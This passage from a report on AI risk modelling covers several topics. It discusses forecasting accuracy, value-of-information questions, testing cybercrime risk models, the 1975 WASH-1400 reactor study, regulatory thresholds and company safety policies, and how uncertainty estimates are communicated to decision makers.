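| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
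|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on such questions should now trust the specialists 3.7 times as much. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, which overstates the evidence. All four results came from AI improving faster than people expected, so they should count as closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

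Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but the typical individual in either group did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. However well the no-change rule scores before a catastrophe, it is useless for warning of one. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

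In the tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that whoever forecast AI progress most accurately is also right about the danger.

The next set of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. Others concern American spending on computer research and the share of people in rich countries who are in the workforce. Researchers will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long-term risks from other forecasters.

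Evidence about AI capabilities tests only some of a model's steps. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance that very advanced AI would arrive in time to matter, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it did, for a total risk of 0.4%. If faster progress raises the first figure to 90%, the total should rise to 1.8%, but the 2% is still untested. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress therefore have to raise their totals, but they may have been right about what happens after advanced AI arrives.

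The absence of a catastrophe so far is also a weak test. Suppose the chance of disaster in the first year after AI reaches a certain level is 20% under one theory and 1% under another. If you start out finding them equally plausible and the year passes without disaster, your confidence in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 45%, because that outcome was likely under both theories.

### Questions that would change an estimate

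A better test would use near-term events that people with different views agree are informative. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such events in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 forecasting questions based on these interviews, then had one panel of eight superforecasters and another of 11 experts assess a selection.

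For each question, panel members estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their estimate of extinction would be if it came. The researchers combined these into a measure called the value of information:

value = P(yes) × *D*(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × *D*(risk if no, risk now)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The researchers divided this value by the most that anyone could learn, which is what an oracle would reveal by saying whether the extinction will happen. The result is the share of their uncertainty that a person expects the answer to remove.

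For example, suppose you estimate the risk at 1%, and an event with a 10% chance of happening would raise your estimate to 5%. If the event doesn't happen, your estimate should fall to about 0.56%, so that the probability-weighted average is still 1%. The question of whether the event will happen scores 9.3% of the maximum. If the event had only a 1% chance and would still raise your estimate to 5%, the question would score 0.75% of the maximum, because you would probably learn almost nothing from the answer.

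Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But the scores were low. The same 2030 question scored best with both groups, at 3.55% with the superforecasters and 1.26% with the experts. The question was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people in some country from, for instance, voting, travelling or using their money. If that happened, the superforecasters would on average multiply their estimates by 13.

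So neither group expected to learn much by 2030 about the risk of extinction. The experts expected to learn far more from whether anyone has built a highly capable AI system that is demonstrably aligned with human intentions by 2070 (a score of 14.7%), but 2070 is too late for an early test. The scores are also rough. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the panels were tiny and that one person with a strong opinion raised the score of the best 2030 question. For every question, at least one person expected to learn little or nothing from the answer.

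The two groups also wanted different evidence. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, theoretical arguments rarely persuaded sceptics, but real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. The worried group would become less worried if AI improved for years without showing such abilities. Because participants made these commitments before knowing the answers, researchers can check in 2030 whether they change their estimates by as much as they said they would. This would test whether participants described their reasoning honestly, even if it can't test the estimates themselves.

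### Checking a model against itself

Some mistakes can be found without new facts because a person's estimates contradict each other. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, the chance of a certain warning event at 5%, and the chance of extinction if that event happens at 10%. The chance of both happening is then 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, which is five times the person's estimate for extinction overall. McCaslin and colleagues used software that detected such contradictions and prompted people to revise their answers.

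Jackson and colleagues suggest similar checks for whole models, including sensitivity analysis and comparing how factors rank in importance when different groups of experts supply the inputs. If the ranking stays the same, the structure is at least stable. Murray and colleagues checked the language model that simulated their experts by giving it an AI system's results on two different hacking tests. Its two estimates of how much the system would help attackers were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Such checks find carelessness and instability, but a model can pass them all and still be wrong, for instance if every probability in it is half the true one.

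An outside reviewer can catch some of those errors. These are the three falsified probabilities, out of 12, from the trial described earlier, which used a model of ransomware:

| Stage | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collection | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

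The false figures would have been hard to notice in the total. The first two alone would have raised the attackers' chance of getting through the three stages from 32% to 69%, but the error in the third stage outweighs them, and together the three lower the chance to 19%. Checking each step can therefore reveal errors that partly cancel in the result.

Unlike most reviewers, this one knew beforehand that some values might be false. Two of his objections were mild, and someone inclined to call every figure a little high would have caught both of those false values. A stronger test would use several reviewers, give them no warning, and count how many genuine values they rejected. Even then, it would measure agreement between specialists, who may share mistaken beliefs about crime.

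### Could records of real attacks test the cybercrime model?

Cybercrime offers the best chance to test a model against real events. SaferAI plans to compare its models with records of attacks but has not yet done so. The 12,000 cases of attempted AI use that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed can help modellers choose which attacks to represent, but testing a model also requires yearly figures for how many of those attacks succeed and how much damage they do.

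A general rise in cybercrime would only weakly support SaferAI's models, because people who reject the models could expect a rise too. A total for all cybercrime would also include many kinds of attack beyond the nine in the models, and wouldn't show how many attacks involved AI.

Jackson and colleagues describe further problems with the records. Sources differ widely in their estimates of damage, which makes it hard to check a model even against past years. The public lists of software weaknesses usually don't record whether an attack involved AI. And as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, there will soon be no attackers working without it who could serve as a baseline.

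Counts of successful attacks would make a better test than losses, which are much noisier because a single enormous attack can outweigh all the others. In the invented example used earlier, AI raises the number of successful attacks from 30 to 108 a year. Chance alone would rarely take the first number above about 41 or the second below about 88, so researchers could distinguish the two cases with one year of reliable counts. Counts still depend on how many victims report attacks, so researchers would need to measure that too.

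Flat yearly losses would count against a model that predicted a tenfold rise, provided the losses were measured the same way each year. However, SaferAI's models assume that every attacker has the AI system and that defences stay the same, so someone defending the models could always say that few criminals had used AI or that companies had improved their security. To rule out these excuses, researchers would also have to record AI use and changes in security, and decide in advance how much of the gap between predicted and actual losses each could explain.

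Some of the detailed predictions are easier to contradict. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempts per attacker are never the main reason for the increase in damage. If the number of criminal groups stayed steady while each made several times as many attempts, the model would be wrong about how AI helps them, even if its total was correct. A rise in attacks that came mostly from new groups would be consistent with the prediction. The models also show ransomware attacks rising considerably on small firms and only slightly on large ones, so the opposite pattern would count against them.

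Jackson and colleagues recommend listing the assumption behind each input, the evidence for it, and the modellers' confidence in it. The modellers can then see which inputs to revise when a much more capable AI system appears or somebody documents a new kind of attack. A public, dated list would also stop them from quietly changing a prediction after it failed.

They also suggest testing parts of a model with controlled trials, such as comparing novice hackers with and without AI. The modellers should compare the trial's result with their estimate before they use it to improve the model, since a model will fit data that went into it. If a model predicts that AI raises the success rate at one stage from 50% to 60%, a trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial could not test the number of attackers or the damage they do, the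 inputs that SaferAI's experts disagreed about most. Data on those will have to come from crime records.

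## What a model can contribute to a decision

A model that nobody can fully test may still improve a decision, because some decisions need much less accuracy than others. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. People mainly use risk models to find out which inputs matter most, choose what to measure next, compare safeguards, and decide whether a risk has crossed a threshold.

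### One safeguard, four uses

Suppose a company can spend $2 million on a safeguard that would prevent an attack costing $100 million. The safeguard pays for itself if the chance of a successful attack is above 2%. The company's model calculates this chance by multiplying the chance that criminals attempt the attack by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of an attempt is between 10% and 25%, with a best estimate of 20%. The chance of success is either 5% or 40%, depending on whether the staff would notice the intruders in time. The modellers think the two are equally likely, so they use the average, 22.5%. The chance of a successful attack could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, with a best estimate of 4.5%. If the company had to decide today, it should buy the safeguard, because it would spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $4.5 million.

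Sensitivity analysis shows which input could change that choice. Varying the chance of an attempt across its whole range moves the risk from 2.25% to 5.6%, and the company should buy the safeguard at either end. Varying the chance of success moves the risk from 1% to 8%, and at 1% the safeguard costs twice what it saves. Research into criminals' intentions would therefore make the estimate more precise but would not change this decision. That remains true once the company knows the chance of success, because the risk is then either at most 1.25%, where it should not buy, or at least 4%, where it should.

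Learning the chance of success is worth up to $500,000 to the company. Without that knowledge, the company spends $2 million on the safeguard. With it, there is a 50% chance that the company finds the risk is only 1%, skips the safeguard and accepts an expected loss of $1 million instead. Otherwise it still buys the safeguard, so its average cost falls to $1.5 million.

Real studies are sometimes wrong, which can lower their value sharply. If a test of the staff is right 80% of the time, a reassuring result still leaves a 20% chance that attackers succeed 40% of the time. The average chance of success is then 12%, and the estimated risk is 2.4%. The company should still buy the safeguard at that risk, so the test wouldn't change its decision and is worthless. A test that is right 90% of the time would lower the estimated risk to 1.7% after a reassuring result, and would be worth $150,000.

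Comparing safeguards can require even less accuracy. If a phishing filter and better backups cost the same, and the filter removes 60% of the risk while the backups remove 30%, the filter is better whether the risk is 0.5% or 10%. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. But a ranking can be wrong if the model leaves something out. If the filter does nothing against attack routes missing from the model, while the backups work equally well against every route, the backups are better when the missing routes account for more than half of the risk.

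Thresholds are the most demanding use because the absolute number matters. If a regulator set a limit of 5%, the company's best estimate of 4.5% would be under it, but if the chance of an attempt is 20%, there is an even chance that the risk is 8%. The company could go ahead under a rule about the average, but not under one that required 90% confidence that the risk is below the limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest that thresholds may need cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, whereas a lower bound may be enough for deciding which safeguards to work on first. Many present methods probably produce lower bounds, so they are better suited to prioritizing safeguards.

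### One conclusion that holds and one that doesn't

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) includes a sensitivity check on how widely a company should release an AI system as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. On the paper's illustrative figures, offering the system to the public would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. The paper compares this with $1 billion, a figure from California law.

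The added harm is proportional to the baseline, the estimate of about $500 billion a year discussed earlier. Across that estimate's tenfold range, the added harm runs from about $14 billion to $136 billion, so it exceeds $1 billion even at the low end. The paper also considers a case in which defenders' own AI cancels the whole increase in common crimes such as phishing. The added harm would then be about $18 billion, or under $4 billion if the baseline were also at its lowest. The conclusion about public release holds under both changes.

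The conclusion about releasing the system only to vetted customers is much less secure. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, vetting would have to cut it to about 1.5% of what public release would cause. That threshold is 7.4% with the lowest baseline and 0.7% with the highest. The paper had no measurements of how well vetting works, only its authors' assumptions. Finding out how often criminals get past customer checks would therefore be more useful than improving the estimate of what cybercrime costs the world.

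Even the more robust conclusion calls for caution, because the law's $1 billion figure refers to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes. Sensitivity analysis can't reveal this kind of problem, where a model measures the wrong thing.

### The reactor study of 1975

The best-documented case of a government using a risk model of this kind is in nuclear power. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, published estimates of the damage a major reactor accident could do. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400*, a history of the later study, that the estimated damage looked alarming and that nobody could say how likely such an accident was. Some experts refused to give a probability because a number would imply that the probability could be known. A 1965 update found even worse consequences,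 and the commission did not publish it. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970, the commission refused but promised a new study.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work from 1972 with a team of more than 50. They built event trees and fault trees for only two reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation, published the result in October 1975 as WASH-1400. In its press release, the NRC put the chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

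Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In September 1978, they praised the method as the best available wherever there was enough data, but said they couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and thought the stated margins of error were far too narrow. One reason was that the study team had no good way to quantify common-cause failures, as when the same faulty maintenance disables two pumps.

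The reviewers also found the study so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it. The team had evaded some good criticisms, and the executive summary made reactors look safer than the study justified. So WASH-1400 had explicit steps and numbers but was not very explainable, and most people knew it only through a summary that left out much of the uncertainty.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In its policy statement, it withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall estimate of accident risk reliable (Lewis, 1979). But it also supported wider use of the method, and expected its staff to keep using parts of the study where the data were good enough. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, the NRC's secretary, Samuel Chilk (1979), ordered that nobody send out the study without the review. *The New York Times*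 reported that the NRC had revoked its support, but the NRC denied this in its reply to a letter written that month (NRC, 2024).

Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks like this mattered more than people thought, and that the huge pipe breaks at the centre of safety planning mattered less. Six months before the accident, Harold Lewis's group had again pointed to small leaks and human error. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the accident restored WASH-1400's credibility.

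One accident is decent evidence that the study ranked the causes well, but little evidence of whether its total was right. The ranking also didn't prevent the accident. A model that correctly identifies a weak point is useful only if somebody then fixes it, and a December 1978 staff survey, which Stephen Lewis enclosed with the policy statement, found only a few cases in which the study had played a substantive part in licensing.

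After the accident, the NRC planned a clearer policy on acceptable risk, with numerical safety goals where possible (NRC, *Task V.A*). An NRC paper (2000) gives one such figure, a one in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have about one such accident a century. The NRC has insisted that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain estimate, because a plant slightly above the target gets attention without automatically breaking the law.

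### How far the comparison with reactors holds

Some of the differences between reactors and AI are smaller than they look. Early reactor engineers, like people who model AI risk today, couldn't list everything that might go wrong. General Electric tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster in 1953 and gave up after eight months, partly because its staff couldn't imagine all the ways a reactor might fail. Many experts still thought the task impossible when Rasmussen began work on WASH-1400. Later studies filled gaps in that report, including its treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error.

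That progress depended on reactors staying much the same for decades. Engineers could test a type of valve, count its failures and use the figure in the next study. An AI system may have a successor within months, and its makers can't test its parts separately. People also keep finding new uses for it, so the list of possible failures grows after its release.

Attackers make the problem harder because a criminal who meets a stronger defence will try something else. A reactor model doesn't need to include this reaction, since worn pipes don't adapt to safety measures. Suppose attackers choose one of two routes, each of which works 30% of the time. If a defence cuts the success rate on one route to 5% and they all switch to the other, their overall success rate is still 30%.

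The comparison is therefore closest for a familiar type of attack on a familiar type of victim, where the stages are fairly stable and there are records of past cases. It is weakest for loss of control, where researchers have no agreed list of stages and no history of failures. The reactor study still supports a modest hope for AI, because its ranking of dangers proved useful even though its stated uncertainty was much too low.

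### Two ways to model a threshold

A regulator setting limits on AI risk could start from detailed scenarios, as SaferAI did for cybercrime, or from a Bayesian network of the whole system. Jackson and some of her colleagues proposed the second approach in a separate 2026 paper. Their network is meant to give the probability that an AI-assisted threat crosses a stated limit, which would trigger an action such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

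For example, a small invented network has two yes-or-no variables: whether an AI system is good enough to plan a major attack (50% likely) and whether defences are weak (40% likely). The outcome is an attack causing over $1 billion of damage.

| AI system | Defences | Chance of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | Weak | 30% |
| Capable | Strong | 5% |
| Not capable | Either | 1% |

With a model and a risk limit, a company can see what evidence would require it to pause and what changes would let it resume. If the system is capable, the chance of the attack is 30% with weak defences and 5% otherwise. The probability of weak defences is 40%, so the chance of the attack for a capable system is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%, or 15%. For a system that isn't capable, it is 1%. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall chance is 8%, and the company may proceed because its limit is 10%. If a test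 then shows that the system is capable, the chance rises to 15% and the company has to pause. It may resume if it reduces the probability of weak defences to 10%, which lowers the chance of the attack to 7.5%.

A scenario model is less direct here, because its main result is expected damage. An expected loss of $50 million a year could mean losing $50 million every year or a 5% chance each year of losing $1 billion, and only the second case would cross the limit. The modeller would have to use the full distribution of results, whose extremes are the least reliable part.

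Scenario models are more useful for choosing a safeguard, because they show the stage at which attackers most often fail. Specialists can also recognise their inputs more easily. A large network needs far more probabilities than experts could meaningfully give, so a regulator might use a small network for the limit and detailed scenarios to estimate that network's most important probabilities.

### What the law requires

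The European Union's Code of Practice calls for companies to estimate risks as well as model them, but the estimates don't have to be numerical. A company may express its estimate as a probability distribution, a range, or a word such as "moderate" (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). It must also leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for improvements in the AI system after the assessment, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that people bypass.

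The Code does not define "state of the art" risk modelling, so the standard can rise as methods improve, but compliance is hard to judge. One company could submit a simulation with several hundred inputs and another a page of scenarios labelled "low" and "moderate", and each could argue that nobody had agreed on a better method.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they will reduce them. It counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. It does not specify how likely such an event must be before a company has to act. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator rather than the company sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues point out.

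Another gap, identified in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, is that SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own safety framework rather than a limit that applies to everyone. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by writing a precise framework than by writing a vague one, which discourages the use of explainable models.

### What companies do

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed 12 companies' AI safety policies in 2025 and found that nine set thresholds for AI capabilities. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Ziosi and colleagues observe that some companies treat a threshold as the point at which to stop, while others use it to decide which safeguards to add. The policies often omit the safety margins called for in the European Code.

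Two releases in April 2026 show how much the choice of thresholds matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten tries. OpenAI put the system in its "High" category for cyber risk, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten tries, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber risk, so the result did not trigger any required precautions under that policy, though Anthropic could still choose to take them.

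*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common rule that any system able to complete the whole attack would need stronger safeguards. The paper stresses that this rule would stand even if its estimates of harm were wrong, because no system before 2026 had completed the attack. This is a good way to limit how much depends on an uncertain model. The model helps explain why the ability matters, and an outsider can test whether a system has it. The rule still has to specify the number of tries and the computing budget, since two successes in ten tries are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, and systems do better with more computing power.

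Thresholds for biological weapons are harder to test. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower of its two thresholds. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its comparable threshold, but treated the system as if it had. Acting before the evidence is conclusive works like a safety margin, though outsiders can't tell how large it is.

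Companies also tend to judge each kind of risk separately. If a system has a 4% chance of causing each of three independent disasters, and the limit for each is 5%, it stays within every limit even though the chance of at least one disaster is 11.5%. Ziosi and colleagues find that company policies rarely explain how to judge the total risk, and that researchers have no agreed way to combine harms as different as deaths, financial losses and violations of rights.

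### The case against relying on the numbers

Critics object that a number looks more scientific than the guess behind it. In an essay on how risk scholars study disasters, Nathaniel Cooke notes that people find numbers persuasive and tend to stay close to the first one they hear, even when it is irrelevant. He also reports that people most often quote the least rigorous estimates of existential risk, such as one person's best guess. A detailed model may make a guess look even more scientific. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data were poor, because it could make results look accurate even though they still depended on weak assumptions.

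A modeller who wants a particular answer can usually find defensible assumptions that produce it. In a model that multiplies six inputs, lowering each input by 20% lowers the result by 74%, though no single change would look outrageous. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has long criticised nuclear safety, argued that reactor risk assessments assumed that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed.

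Even honest modellers can build their conclusions into the inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* chose the number of attacks, their success rates and their costs so that ten kinds of cybercrime added up to $500 billion. The paper acknowledges that the large share it gives to common crimes is therefore a modelling choice, not a finding. A reader who saw only the results table could easily mistake that share for evidence.

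Models of AI risk can also be out of date by the time anyone reads them. One of the tests behind SaferAI's cybercrime model became outdated within months. Some critics would reject even a current and honestly presented model as a basis for restricting people, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave about political legitimacy.

These objections are strongest against using a model for thresholds, where a modest change in one input can reverse the result. They are weaker against using it to find weak points. An expert who gives an opinion without a model can be just as biased and out of date, and it is harder to see how. But people usually give a calculation more weight than an informal opinion, so the critics are right that a bad model can do more damage than a bad guess.

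### Deciding without a single probability

Some methods avoid choosing one probability. In scenario planning, a group writes a set of very different but plausible accounts of the future, usually three to five, and looks for plans that would work tolerably in all of them. Cooke explains that the aim is usually a plan that people can adapt, rather than the best plan for the most likely future. A government might imagine one future in which AI progress stalls, another in which criminals adopt powerful open models, and a third in which a few companies control the best systems. Better incident reporting would help in all three, but a licensing scheme designed for a few large companies might fail in the second.

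Another method compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the alternative. The company with the $2 million safeguard might decline to say which risk between 0.5% and 10% is most likely. If the risk is 0.5%, buying the safeguard costs $1.5 million more on average than not buying it. If the risk is 10%, not buying it costs $8 million more on average. A company that wants to limit its largest possible regret should therefore buy the safeguard, and it can reach that decision without assigning probabilities to the risks in that range.

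The method still needs numbers. If the range were 0% to 3%, buying could waste $2 million while not buying could cost only an extra $1 million, so the advice would reverse. Someone must also decide which possibilities are worth considering, and a single extreme scenario can dominate the answer. For example, adding a 50% risk to the list without evidence makes almost any precaution look wise.

Fixed rules are a third option. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with requirements that apply regardless of any calculation. Reactor designers, for example, have to show that a plant can withstand certain accidents, such as the loss of outside electrical power. Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to combine the two approaches too, but they acknowledge that strong guarantees are hard to give for systems whose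 inner workings nobody fully understands. For example, proving that a company can shut down a system is much harder than writing a rule that requires it.

These alternatives do not have a better record than risk models. Cooke points out that scenario exercises often make no firm predictions, so it is hard to tell good methods from bad ones, and researchers have rarely tried. Plans designed to work tolerably in every scenario can also waste money when the future is fairly predictable. For AI, it makes sense to use a quantitative model where there is data, as with common cybercrime, and to rely more on scenarios and fixed rules where there is none.

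### Who should build, check and update the models

AI companies know the most about their own systems, so some participants in the workshop wanted them to build at least the basic risk models. Outside evaluators would then challenge those models using their own information. Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement in which independent experts audit the companies' models and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This would keep a company from choosing both the risk estimate and the acceptable level of risk.

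The evaluators need to be independent too. Workshop participants warned that an organisation shouldn't sell services to a company and later audit it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 for that reason, but critics still suspected that the reactor study it had begun favoured the industry.

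Secrecy is harder to deal with. Full details of a model of weapons or cyberattacks could help attackers, but readers can't trace a result to inputs they aren't allowed to see. Workshop participants favoured giving different audiences different levels of detail. For example, a company could publish its model's structure and show which inputs matter most, while a trusted technical body checks the sensitive numbers. Participants also wanted legal protection for companies that report a danger in good faith before fixing it. They pointed to a NASA programme for collecting aviation safety reports. The programme began because companies hesitated to share data with their regulator.

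A body like the UN's climate panel could compare models from several groups, so that the result would not depend on a single team's assumptions. The workshop noted that the climate panel works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer lower estimates. AI companies and the governments that back them would have similar reasons to press for low estimates.

Someone also has to keep the models current, and participants worried that there was too little money for this. They thought modellers should update a model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. Modellers can identify some of the important changes in advance. In the example of the $2 million safeguard, the decision to buy reverses if the chance that an attempt succeeds falls below 10% while the chance of an attempt stays at 20%. If the company records that threshold with its decision, whoever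 maintains the model will know which new evidence would be a reason to reconsider.

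## How to present estimates to decision makers

Most people knew the 1975 reactor study only through its summary, and a minister may see only one sentence about the results of an AI risk model. That sentence should give the event, the period, the policies assumed, whose judgement the estimate is, the range and what the range means, and the assumptions that change the result most. If the minister reads only that "the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%", each missing item leaves room for very different interpretations.

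| Missing item | One reading of "5%" | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A cyberattack that does over $1 billion of damage | Human extinction |
| Period | 5% in total by 2100, or about 0.07% a year | 5% every year, or 40% over ten years |
| Policies assumed | 5% if governments do nothing more | 17% if they do nothing more (a 25% chance) and 1% if they act |
| Whose judgement | One person's guess | The average of ten experts, nine of whom said 1% and one 41% |
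| Range | Between 4% and 6% | Between 0.1% and 30% |
| Main assumption | 5% however companies handle security | 2% if they improve it soon (a two-thirds chance) and 11% if they don't |

Readers can easily overlook the policy assumption behind an estimate. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. People would try to deflect it, so a forecaster sure of their success would put the risk near zero. But if people took that figure as a reason not to act, the risk would rise. Similarly, a minister who sees 5% and decides to do nothing more should be looking at the 17%.

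In March 2026 Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about a book Soares had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reports a median estimate of a 70% chance that "unimpeded" AI development would cause extinction or a severe loss of power. Someone who accepts that estimate, but thinks development is only 50% likely to go unimpeded and the risk is otherwise 4%, should put the overall risk at 37%. A headline of "70% risk from AI" would hide both the "unimpeded" condition and the fact that the respondents had chosen to attend such an event.

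Ranges also need a label that states what they measure. Saeri and colleagues give a 21.5% average chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the experts' average opinion, but readers could mistake it for a range for the risk itself. If experts' answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a survey of 100 experts gives an interval of about 5 points either side of the average. A survey of 400 halves that, even if the experts disagree as much as before. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", but readers need that sentence beside the figures.

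### What people hear in "likely"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Agencies have since given such words fixed meanings, but readers don't always share them. According to an earlier review cited in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), people usually take "likely" to mean 69%, "very likely" 85% and "almost certain" 86%. They take "unlikely" to mean 16%, although American intelligence guidelines use it for 20% to 45%. An analyst who follows the guidelines and calls a 40% risk "unlikely" will leave many readers thinking it is less than half that.

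Lists of probability words can be improved by basing them on evidence about what the words mean to people. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built such lists in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood them better than the lists that the UN's climate panel and American and British intelligence were using.

People also react differently to the same number. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. But because Khan gave a number, others could at least see the misunderstanding, whereas nobody would have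 known that she meant 15% if she had said "a small risk".

### Whether a range lowers trust

Officials and scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw the number alone, some saw it with a range, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal caveat. The difference between the number alone and the number with a range was not statistically significant.

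Across the first four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website showed no loss of trust when an article gave a range for the unemployment rate.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with Covid statistics and 10,519 people in 12 countries. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and the verbal caveat by 0.26. They then showed some of 2,309 British people a forecast of 591 deaths a day, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. Including the range made no significant difference to trust. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which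 a range for future Covid deaths reduced trust in scientists.

A range may be harmless partly because readers take little notice of it. In the British study, people who saw the range did not consider the number any more uncertain than people who saw it alone. Van der Bles and colleagues also found that doubling or halving the width of a range did not change how uncertain people thought the number was. Someone presenting a risk of "5% (range 0.1% to 30%)" therefore can't assume that readers will understand how uncertain the estimate is. It would be safer to add what each end would mean for the decision, such as "at 0.1% the safeguard is a waste of money, and at 30% it is well worth the money".

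These experiments also used official statistics and epidemic models, which rest on far more data than estimates of AI catastrophe do. A range for AI risk needs a specific sentence about the evidence behind it, such as "these figures are twelve people's opinions, and no such attack has ever happened". That is more informative than "there is some uncertainty", though the experiments didn't test how such a sentence affects trust.

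### How numbers affect officials

One argument for giving estimates in words is that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage officials to act on it. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 407 national security officials at two American military colleges and 3,017 people online. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, and rated their support on a seven-point scale. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others read that there was a 65% chance they were there.

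The numbers did not increase support for acting. In the online group, average support was 0.45 points lower with numbers. Among 199 officials who judged only the hostage rescue, support for acting fell from 5.3 to 4.5 with numbers, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1. In the main group of 208 officials, the numbers had no significant effect on overall support.

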